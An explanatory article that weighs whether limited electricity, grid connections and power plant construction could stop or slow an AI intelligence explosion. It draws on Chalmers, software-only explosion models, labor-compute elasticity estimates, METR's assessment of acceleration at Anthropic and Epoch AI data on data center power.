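# Electricity and grid capacity as limits on an intelligence explosion

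## The argument that electricity could stop an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid growth in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI). It would begin once AI systems do the research that improves AI, with each improvement making them better at that research. This research takes electricity, because it runs on very large numbers of chips in data centers. Software can change in a day, but building a power plant or a high-voltage line takes years. A shortage of electricity might therefore slow an intelligence explosion or prevent it.

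The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The passage does not mention what would power the machines.

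In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned that passage into an argument with explicit steps. He uses AI to mean a system with at least human-level intelligence, AI+ to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one whose intelligence exceeds that human's by at least as much as that human's exceeds a mouse's. The argument is that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. The last step is Good's, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers gives each step a loose timescale (centuries for the arrival of AI, decades for each later step) and qualifies it with "absent defeaters".

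Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are motivational: people or machines may not want to build the next system, or may actively prevent others from building it. Others are situational, and these "include disasters and resource limitations". He repeats this distinction in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of resources such as energy, "and the same is possible here". But he thinks foreseeable energy resources will probably suffice for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems would probably find new ways to exploit energy. He considers motivational defeaters more likely.

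Chalmers dismisses the objection quickly, and he considers whether the world has enough energy. The current worry is somewhat different, namely whether enough power plants, lines and grid connections can enter service in the few years that an explosion might take. If "soon after" means within decades, a ten-year wait for power plants would not refute his conclusion. Electricity is a serious objection mainly to the view that an explosion will take months or a few years.

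Resource limits are also hard to classify in Chalmers's scheme, as he admits in a footnote. If a laboratory cannot power its next training run, one could say that it had the capacity to build the next system but met with bad luck, or that it never had the capacity. Chalmers allows either answer and says that the choice matters little to his argument.

Many doubts about an intelligence explosion have nothing to do with electricity. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that Chalmers's defense does not rescue it. If Thorstad is right, the explosion fails even with unlimited electricity. The electricity argument matters only if the feedback would otherwise be strong enough to cause an explosion.

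### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Sustained acceleration needs a growing amount of compute, the computation available for training, experiments and running AI systems.
2. Growing compute needs growing electric power, even after gains in efficiency.
3. No source can supply that power fast enough.
4. The shortfall stops the acceleration and does not merely slow it.

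If all four hold, electricity prevents the explosion. Someone who rejects only one of them can still expect an explosion.

Premise 1 is not obvious, because AI also improves through better methods. Researchers measure this by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of roughly 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by a little over 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. A freeze on new chips would remove the two hardware factors and leave the factor of 3, provided that algorithmic progress can continue without more chips.

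The argument depends on that proviso. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with human labor and training compute held fixed. This requires a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency to raise the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, counting every way the gain feeds back into research. If the pace rises by less than 1%, growth fades, and at exactly 1% it is a steady exponential. If the condition holds and continues to hold, premise 1 is false, because the acceleration needs no new chips and so no new power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) traces the objection to the assumption that compute and cognitive labor are complements, meaning roughly that more of one is worth little without more of the other. For example, a thousand new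 researchers would add little without chips to test their ideas on.

The power a developer needs equals the compute it wants divided by the computation it gets from each watt. If it wants four times the compute and gets twice as much from each watt, it needs twice the power. Efficiency gains therefore refute premise 2 only if they keep up with the growth in compute.

Premise 3 rules out every source of power, so a single source that delivers in time would refute it, whether that is a gas turbine on the site, an existing nuclear plant or spare capacity on the grid. "Fast enough" is also meaningless without a deadline. Some of the power could also be diverted from existing uses, since AI still accounts for a small part of the world's electricity use and AI companies use only some of their share for research.

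People often overlook premise 4, but without it the first three premises establish only a delay. Genewein and colleagues list energy among the resources for which demand may grow too fast, in the same entry as investment, chips, data center sites and rare earths. They say greater efficiency, revenue from deployed AI and a large build-out of infrastructure could counter this. They treat whether such bottlenecks would halt progress for years or merely slow it as an open research question.

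### Power, energy and the grid

A watt is a rate of electricity use, and a watt-hour is the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day.

The difference matters for premise 4. Suppose a training run takes 216 gigawatt-hours. A site with 100 megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts) finishes it in 90 days, and a site with 50 megawatts and half as many of the same chips finishes it in about 180. A shortage of power therefore delays a job of fixed size. It becomes a barrier when jobs keep growing faster than the power supply, or when the wait is so long that nobody starts.

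A data center's power can be given as IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or as facility power, which is what the whole site draws, including cooling and the losses from converting the current. If the overhead is one fifth of IT power, a site with 100 megawatts of equipment needs 120 megawatts from its supplier. Dividing facility power by the power of a single chip therefore overestimates the number of chips.

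"The grid cannot supply it" is also ambiguous, because generation, transmission and connections can each run short while the others are plentiful. Generation is the production of electricity at a power plant. Transmission carries it over long distances on high-voltage lines. A connection joins one site to the grid through its own substation and transformers, and the grid operator has to study and approve it first, often after the applicant has spent years in a queue. A region may have idle plants but no line to the data center, and a site directly beneath a transmission line may have no permission to draw from it. Generators on the data center's own land avoid both the lines and the queue, but the owner still has to find turbines and fuel.

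### What the compute is for

Companies use compute to train models, to run experiments and to run finished models (inference). Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks or months. Experiments are trial runs that show which ideas to use in the next large training run. Companies use inference to serve customers and to run any AI systems that work as researchers. An automated researcher therefore needs compute both for its own inference and for the experiments that test its ideas.

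Experiments take more than an outsider might guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development went to final training runs, and 90% to experiments. The mix has since shifted. They also quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. (A share that grows a hundredfold must have started at 1% or less.)

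The split matters because a company can move chips from one use to another without new power lines. Genewein and colleagues suppose that a laboratory wants about twenty times as many artificial researchers. They think it could probably have them within hours by giving them priority over other work on the same machines. The laboratory would lose revenue, which helps to pay for the next chips. Still, a company whose total power supply has stopped growing can keep expanding its research for some time.

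### Four outcomes

The claim that electricity will prevent an intelligence explosion can describe four outcomes. Only two of them would make premise 4 true, one in which the explosion never starts and one in which it starts and then stalls.

An intelligence explosion can't start if the first AI system able to carry AI research forward takes more power to build than anyone can obtain. For example, it might need a five-gigawatt training site when the largest site anyone can connect has two gigawatts. This has become less plausible as AI systems have taken on more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an April 2026 comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at making AI research decisions. That falls well short of running a laboratory, but Anthropic evidently had enough power to train the model.

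Early progress would look like an intelligence explosion even if it later stalled. AI researchers might double algorithmic efficiency five times in a year, then find that every remaining idea needs an experiment too large for the power they have. Cunningham and colleagues call temporary accelerations of this kind "growth spurts". Their simplest case has two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If the processes require 90 and 10 units of compute, and AI can improve only the larger one, the total can fall from 100 to nearly 10, but no further. Their example concerns algorithms, but experiments too large for the available power could impose a similar limit.

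In a slower explosion, the feedback continues but each cycle takes longer. For example, new generations of models might arrive every eighteen months because each has to wait for a new site, even though the research takes only six. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of each cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can grow toward infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. That would be impossible if every generation had to wait for construction. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could bring a larger gain than the one before.

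*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) roughly estimates the delay using a model similar to that of an epidemic. A reproduction number above one means that each gain in research ability produces a larger one in the next cycle. The model also includes a cap on physical compute, meant to cover power, cooling and construction. The cap limits which systems anyone can deploy but does not change the reproduction number. In the paper's example, superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of human-level AI, and physical capacity grows by about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). Without the cap, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes about 12 years. If capacity is twice what human-level AI needs when it arrives, the cap lengthens this to nearly 16 years under these assumptions. If capacity is only three quarters of what human-level AI needs, human-level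 AI itself arrives a little over a year late.

Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and 28% is very slow compared with the growth of about 3.3 times a year in total chip capacity that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More importantly, Burtsev points out that the scenarios leave out how compute can strengthen the feedback itself, for instance by shortening development cycles. If that effect is large, a power shortage could push the reproduction number below one and stall the explosion instead of only delaying it.

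Finally, limited electricity may lower the ceiling of an intelligence explosion without slowing its early growth. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a limit. In the standard equation for an S-curve, the growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. If two processes start at 1 and have ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000, then when they reach 10, the first is growing at 99% of its unconstrained rate and the second at almost exactly 100%. An observer could hardly tell them apart at that point, although the second will end a thousand times higher. Similarly, a company might design better and better AI systems without delay until the best one it can run uses all its electricity. Chalmers argues that the laws of physics also limit intelligence, but probably not anywhere near the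 human level. The power supply would set a lower ceiling than physics does. Whether that ceiling would also be lower than AI++ depends on how much intelligence a gigawatt can run.

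## Whether faster AI research needs more computing power

Premise 1 is that sustained acceleration needs a growing amount of compute. It is false if software-only improvement (capability growth from better algorithms and data with a fixed stock of chips) can accelerate by itself.

If AI systems working as researchers find a way to get the same result from less computation, the laboratory can run more copies of them on the chips it already owns. It can also use the freed computation to train a better model, which makes each researcher more capable. The larger or better workforce then looks for the next improvement, and no step requires new chips. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the process might speed up, hold steady or fade.

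### A fixed site of one gigawatt

A data center with one gigawatt of facility power could hold about 700,000 chips if each matched an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, and drew about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other overhead. If the owner used half of them to run AI researchers, and each researcher needed ten chips (an invented figure), the site could run 35,000 researchers. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would reduce the requirement to five chips per researcher, so the site could run 70,000. After ten doublings, it could run nearly 36 million on the same one gigawatt. Newer chips that do more computation per watt would provide a separate gain.

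Genewein and colleagues point out that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is their conservative rate, then after two years a one-gigawatt site would do work that would have needed nine gigawatts at the start. They also cite an estimate of six times a year, which would raise that figure to 36 gigawatts.

The example is too generous, partly because it treats efficiency in running models and efficiency in training them as one number, although a laboratory might improve one much faster than the other. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two in an appendix. Efficiency in running models determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips, and efficiency in training determines how good those researchers are.

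Twice as many AI researchers may not make twice as many discoveries, because extra copies add little once they run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labor cost around $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The result for the agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence.

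### When the acceleration sustains itself

An acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1%. Economists call such a percentage response an elasticity. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, the total elasticity has two parts:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

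The direct effect is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for new ones. The corresponding effect in industries from agriculture to semiconductors is well below 1, and growth has stayed steady only because the number of researchers kept rising. The rest of the formula describes a new feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms.

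An intelligence explosion would be fairly slow if the total elasticity, E, were only slightly above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then take 80 months if E is exactly 1 and 161 months if E is 0.8. If E is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and ten take 46 months. So even a self-sustaining acceleration could take almost four years to produce a thousandfold gain, unless AI researchers also bring a large jump in speed at the start.

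To estimate where AI research stands today, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. One is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the people and chips used to improve it. Another is how much efficiency raises capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and find that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 in the units of their formula.

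The remaining factor is how much more research gets done for each additional point of capability. Hardly anyone has measured this, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate the value at which acceleration would become self-sustaining, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

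Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is 9% for each additional point a model scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. On these numbers, AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each additional point is rising.

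The result is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, so the calibration is useful mostly for identifying what to measure. The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate and cites a survey of technical workers in which reported gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would lower the 9% a point to about 4%. But the paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of development. Using that instead of the factor of 3, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9%.

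### How large a software-only explosion could be

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether present AI systems are good enough to sustain an acceleration. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI can do all of the research, the returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated the size and speed of that acceleration in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

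Their simulation starts when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute never grows after that. Three uncertain quantities determine what follows:

- The initial speed-up. Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r. This is how strongly additional AI labor raises the pace of progress, divided by how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which is equivalent to a total elasticity above 1. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
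- The distance to the limit. Software can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before no further gains are possible, and r falls toward zero as it gets there.

Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of values from these ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten years into one, and about a 40% chance that it compresses three years into four months. A year of AI progress here means the total progress made in a year at recent rates, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. Software alone would therefore have to make six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of total progress.

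Three years of progress corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If the one-gigawatt site achieved that increase with its original chips, it would match a 1,000-gigawatt site running the old software. Such an acceleration would make premise 1 false over the period that matters most.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. The most speculative number is how much more efficient training can become before it reaches a limit. They reason that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and then guess how much further it could improve. They also assume that nobody pauses to check the new systems for safety or legal risk.

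Davidson and Houlden's median for r implies acceleration, whereas the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that AI has not reached that point yet. The results are compatible because AI that only helps engineers leaves humans as a bottleneck, and Davidson and Houlden start after that bottleneck is gone. It matters more whether experiments would then become the bottleneck.

### Why experiments might hold it back

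The main objection to a software-only explosion is that a larger AI workforce would still need more chips to test its ideas. If this objection is right, premise 1 is true.

How much faster AI research depends on more compute is determined by the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which measures how readily a laboratory can replace one with the other. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 raises its compute per researcher by about 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase is only about 5%, because researchers and compute are useful mainly in combination. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

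The table shows how much total research effort grows if AI labor grows and compute stays fixed, using a standard formula that weights the two equally.

| Growth in AI labor | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

Research effort can never more than double at an elasticity of 0.5, however many AI researchers there are, but it has no limit at an elasticity of 1 or above. The columns differ fairly little in the top row, so even good data on a tenfold increase in labor would leave a lot of doubt about the effect of a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, and a lower value would weaken their forecast.

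In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu conclude that if labor and compute are substitutes, an explosion is possible as long as the growing AI workforce outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If labor and compute are complements, research effort reaches a limit, and an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

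They then tried to measure the elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade. They estimated how much each company's compute per employee rose as this happened, after allowing for fixed differences between the companies.

The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. But a second version of the test gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers add nothing without more experiments.

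The results conflict because the two versions count different inputs. The version that gave 2.58 counts raw compute. Its price fell, companies bought much more of it, and the share of spending on wages fell, as happens when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. The version that gave −0.10 counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If training runs grow fourfold in a year while compute per dollar rises by half, a full-size experiment costs about 2.7 times as much as it did a year earlier. The price of experiments therefore rose faster than wages, but companies still shifted their spending toward experiments, as buyers do when an input has no replacement.

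It is hard to say which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for raw compute. But if the raw compute version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio would not affect their estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The estimate for large experiments could be "badly wrong", because the assumption makes the number of such experiments constant. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments suggests a very different ratio, although the categories may not match exactly.

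How much computing power faster AI research needs depends largely on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. AI researchers might get better at making such predictions, or at choosing which experiments to run, which would speed up research without new chips.

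Another difficulty is that some algorithms may help only when a developer has enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In the initial phase of training, the rate was a factor of about 2.5 a year for large runs and 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they are too advanced for the available training compute, and capability doesn't improve until the developer gets more chips.

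They also suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept building larger clusters and had no reason to look for anything else. If chips stopped arriving, developers would look for methods that work on small runs, as academic laboratories already do. A laboratory short of power might therefore lose some time changing direction and then continue.

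### From a shortage of experiments to a shortage of power

Even if research can go only as fast as the supply of compute for experiments allows, faster research wouldn't necessarily need more electricity right away, because a company can first move chips from serving customers to running experiments.

How much a company can increase its research compute by reallocation depends on the share research already gets. If research gets a quarter of the company's compute, reallocation can at most quadruple it. That equals about 14 months of growth if the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3 times a year. If research already gets half, reallocation can at most double it, which equals about seven months of growth. These gains happen only once and cost the company revenue, but an extra year of growth is a lot if the intelligence explosion takes a year or two.

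Better algorithms also free up chips that now serve customers. Suppose the one-gigawatt site uses 420,000 of its chips for customers and 280,000 for research. If the efficiency of running models triples in a year and customer demand stays the same, 140,000 chips can serve customers. Moving the other 280,000 to research would double research compute without adding power. In practice, customer demand has grown each year, so the company would have to turn some customers away to free that many chips.

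Even if AI research strictly requires experiments, electricity becomes a limit only after some delay. A company reaches that limit once it has moved all the chips it can spare to experiments and still needs more. Models with an explicit cap on physical compute can represent that stage, but they tend to leave out the chips a company can reassign before then.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5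 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

That last finding bears on premise 1, because this acceleration would not have happened if progress could speed up only when compute grew faster. But METR observed Anthropic's software improving faster while the company's compute was still growing, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with training compute fixed.

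Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much software progress must have sped up. Overall progress combines software progress with growth in compute, so if compute grows at its old rate and overall progress still doubles, software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software progress also depends on experiments, so researchers' own work must have sped up by more than that. If labor and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, the speed-up in labor is the square of the speed-up in software, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally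 report a gain of about 12 times.

This is weak evidence against the strictest form of the objection about experiments. In the table, research effort can at most double with an elasticity of 0.5, and most of Cotra's range for software progress is above twofold. With an elasticity of 1, a twelvefold gain in labor would raise research effort about 3.5-fold, somewhat more than the top of her range. However, the comparison relies on self-reports and equal weights, and a different weighting would change the twofold limit.

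The acceleration may also be smaller than 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to other work.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help most in judging whether a shortage of chips, and so of power, would stop the acceleration.

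As a rough calculation, suppose that software and compute each contributed half of AI progress before AI began to speed up research, and that software now improves three times as fast. Overall progress is then twice as fast as before. If compute stopped growing but software kept its new pace, progress would still be 1.5 times the old rate. If software also fell back to its old pace because there was too little compute for experiments, progress would drop to half the old rate.

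## How much electricity AI uses and how fast demand grows

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW of electricity, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The total has probably risen by half or more since then. So premise 2, that growing compute needs more power even after efficiency gains, has held so far. It is less clear how much of this power goes to AI research, the use that matters for an intelligence explosion.

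### Counting chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, and multiplies each number by the chip's rated maximum power. It then multiplies the total by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. The chips therefore account for about 12 of the 30 GW.

The estimate could be off by a lot. For individual chips and quarters, most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The multiplier of 2.5 comes from one kind of server, but according to the database's notes, a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Using a multiplier of 2 would lower the total to 24 GW.

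Some of the chips were also not running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. That would be very roughly 18 to 24 GW of power.

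Two rough calculations give a total of around 50 GW for AI power in late 2026. The first uses Epoch AI's list of 99 large AI data centers, which together have 20.4 GW of facility power. In September, when the list had 86 sites, they held 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. If the 99 sites have about the same share of the world's AI power, the total is 46 GW. The second calculation starts from the 30 GW. AI compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and hardware does about 40% more computation per watt each year. At those rates, power would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year and reach 56 GW at the end of 2026.

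### The largest sites

Large data centers are hard to hide because their huge chillers and cooling towers show up in satellite images. Epoch AI measures this equipment to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. It also uses permits and company announcements. When it knows the type and number of chips, it uses a more reliable method, which is to multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip. Its estimates of the computers' power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

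In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second, with 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which moved it into first place. Its true capacity could easily be anywhere from 890 to 1,740 MW, so the ranking is not very reliable.

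According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, the record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Capacity has grown faster than power because efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This improvement slows the growth in power considerably but is far too small to stop it.

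Known construction plans fall short of this trend. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4 GW in the spring of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.263 GW. But the list includes only projects where construction has started. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt, so a larger site could still appear in time.

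### Capacity, draw and consumption

The figures above are capacities, meaning the most power that chips or sites could draw. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers actually draw 60–80% of capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Yearly consumption is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a thousand gigawatt-hours. A constant draw of one gigawatt consumes 8.76 TWh a year.

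AI used roughly 130 TWh of electricity in 2025, if its capacity doubled from 15 to 30 GW during the year and the chips and their overheads drew 70% of capacity. Under those assumptions, capacity averaged about 22 GW and the power drawn averaged about 15 GW. The total is about half the 263 TWh that 30 GW would consume at full power for a year. All data centers, including those not used for AI, consumed 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts data centers at around 1.5% of the world's electricity.

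Growth rates also depend on the measure. The IEA reports that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, and that the capacity of "AI factories", the most advanced of these sites, more than tripled in 18 months, which is slightly more than doubling each year. OpenAI's disclosed capacity grew even faster, roughly tripling each year. It had 0.2 GW in late 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025.

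### How much of it goes to research

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. Research and development had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI bases its Anthropic estimates on press reports of the company's 2025 finances, which put spending on training models at $4.1 billion. The reports also give revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost about $2.7 billion. On these figures, research and development would have used about 60% of Anthropic's compute, though Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

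Smaller companies with few customers spend a larger share on research. The accounts that two Chinese developers published when they went public imply a share of about 79% for MiniMax and about 95% for Z.ai. The best estimate for a leading laboratory is 50% to 60%.

Final training runs use less than 25% of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A laboratory therefore needs much more power for research than for its largest training run alone.

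These shares allow a rough estimate of how much power research uses. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If power divides the same way as compute spending, research used a little under 1 GW at OpenAI and a little over 0.8 GW at Anthropic, together about 6% of the 30 GW. Outside forecasters expect each company to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. At the same shares, research at the two companies would together use about 6 GW, somewhat more than a tenth of the world's AI capacity.

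The leading laboratories could expand their research a great deal without increasing AI's total power use, by renting computing capacity that others use now. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In its example, the top two start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total, so they have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, a leading laboratory can grow hardly any faster than the industry.

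Some of the capacity that serves customers may not be available for research, though. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that those two developers may be unable to reassign the chips involved. Counting this capacity might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%.

### Forecasts to 2030

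The power industry's research institute EPRI worked with Epoch AI on *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which projects more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States. EPRI compares several ways of extrapolating, all from a starting point of 10 GW in 2025:

| What continues | Annual growth | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in installed chips, less efficiency gains | 64% | 120 GW |
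| Fast expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
| Growth in big technology companies' investment at the 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW |
| Much slower growth in that investment | 5% | 60 GW |

The starting point of 10 GW now looks too low, since Epoch AI later counted 30 GW at the end of 2025, although some of the difference is because the 10 GW describes early 2025. If the total is now about 50 GW, it would double to 100 GW around the start of 2028 at 1.9 times a year, and around the end of 2028 even at 40% a year.

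EPRI also forecasts the power needed for the largest training run, in a calculation that illustrates premise 2 on a small scale. Training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. Hardware gets 33–52% more efficient each year, and training runs get 10–20% longer, which spreads the same work over more days. Dividing compute growth by these two factors gives power growth of about 2.6 times a year, from around 100 MW in early 2025 to 4–16 GW in 2030. EPRI considers the upper end less likely to be achievable.

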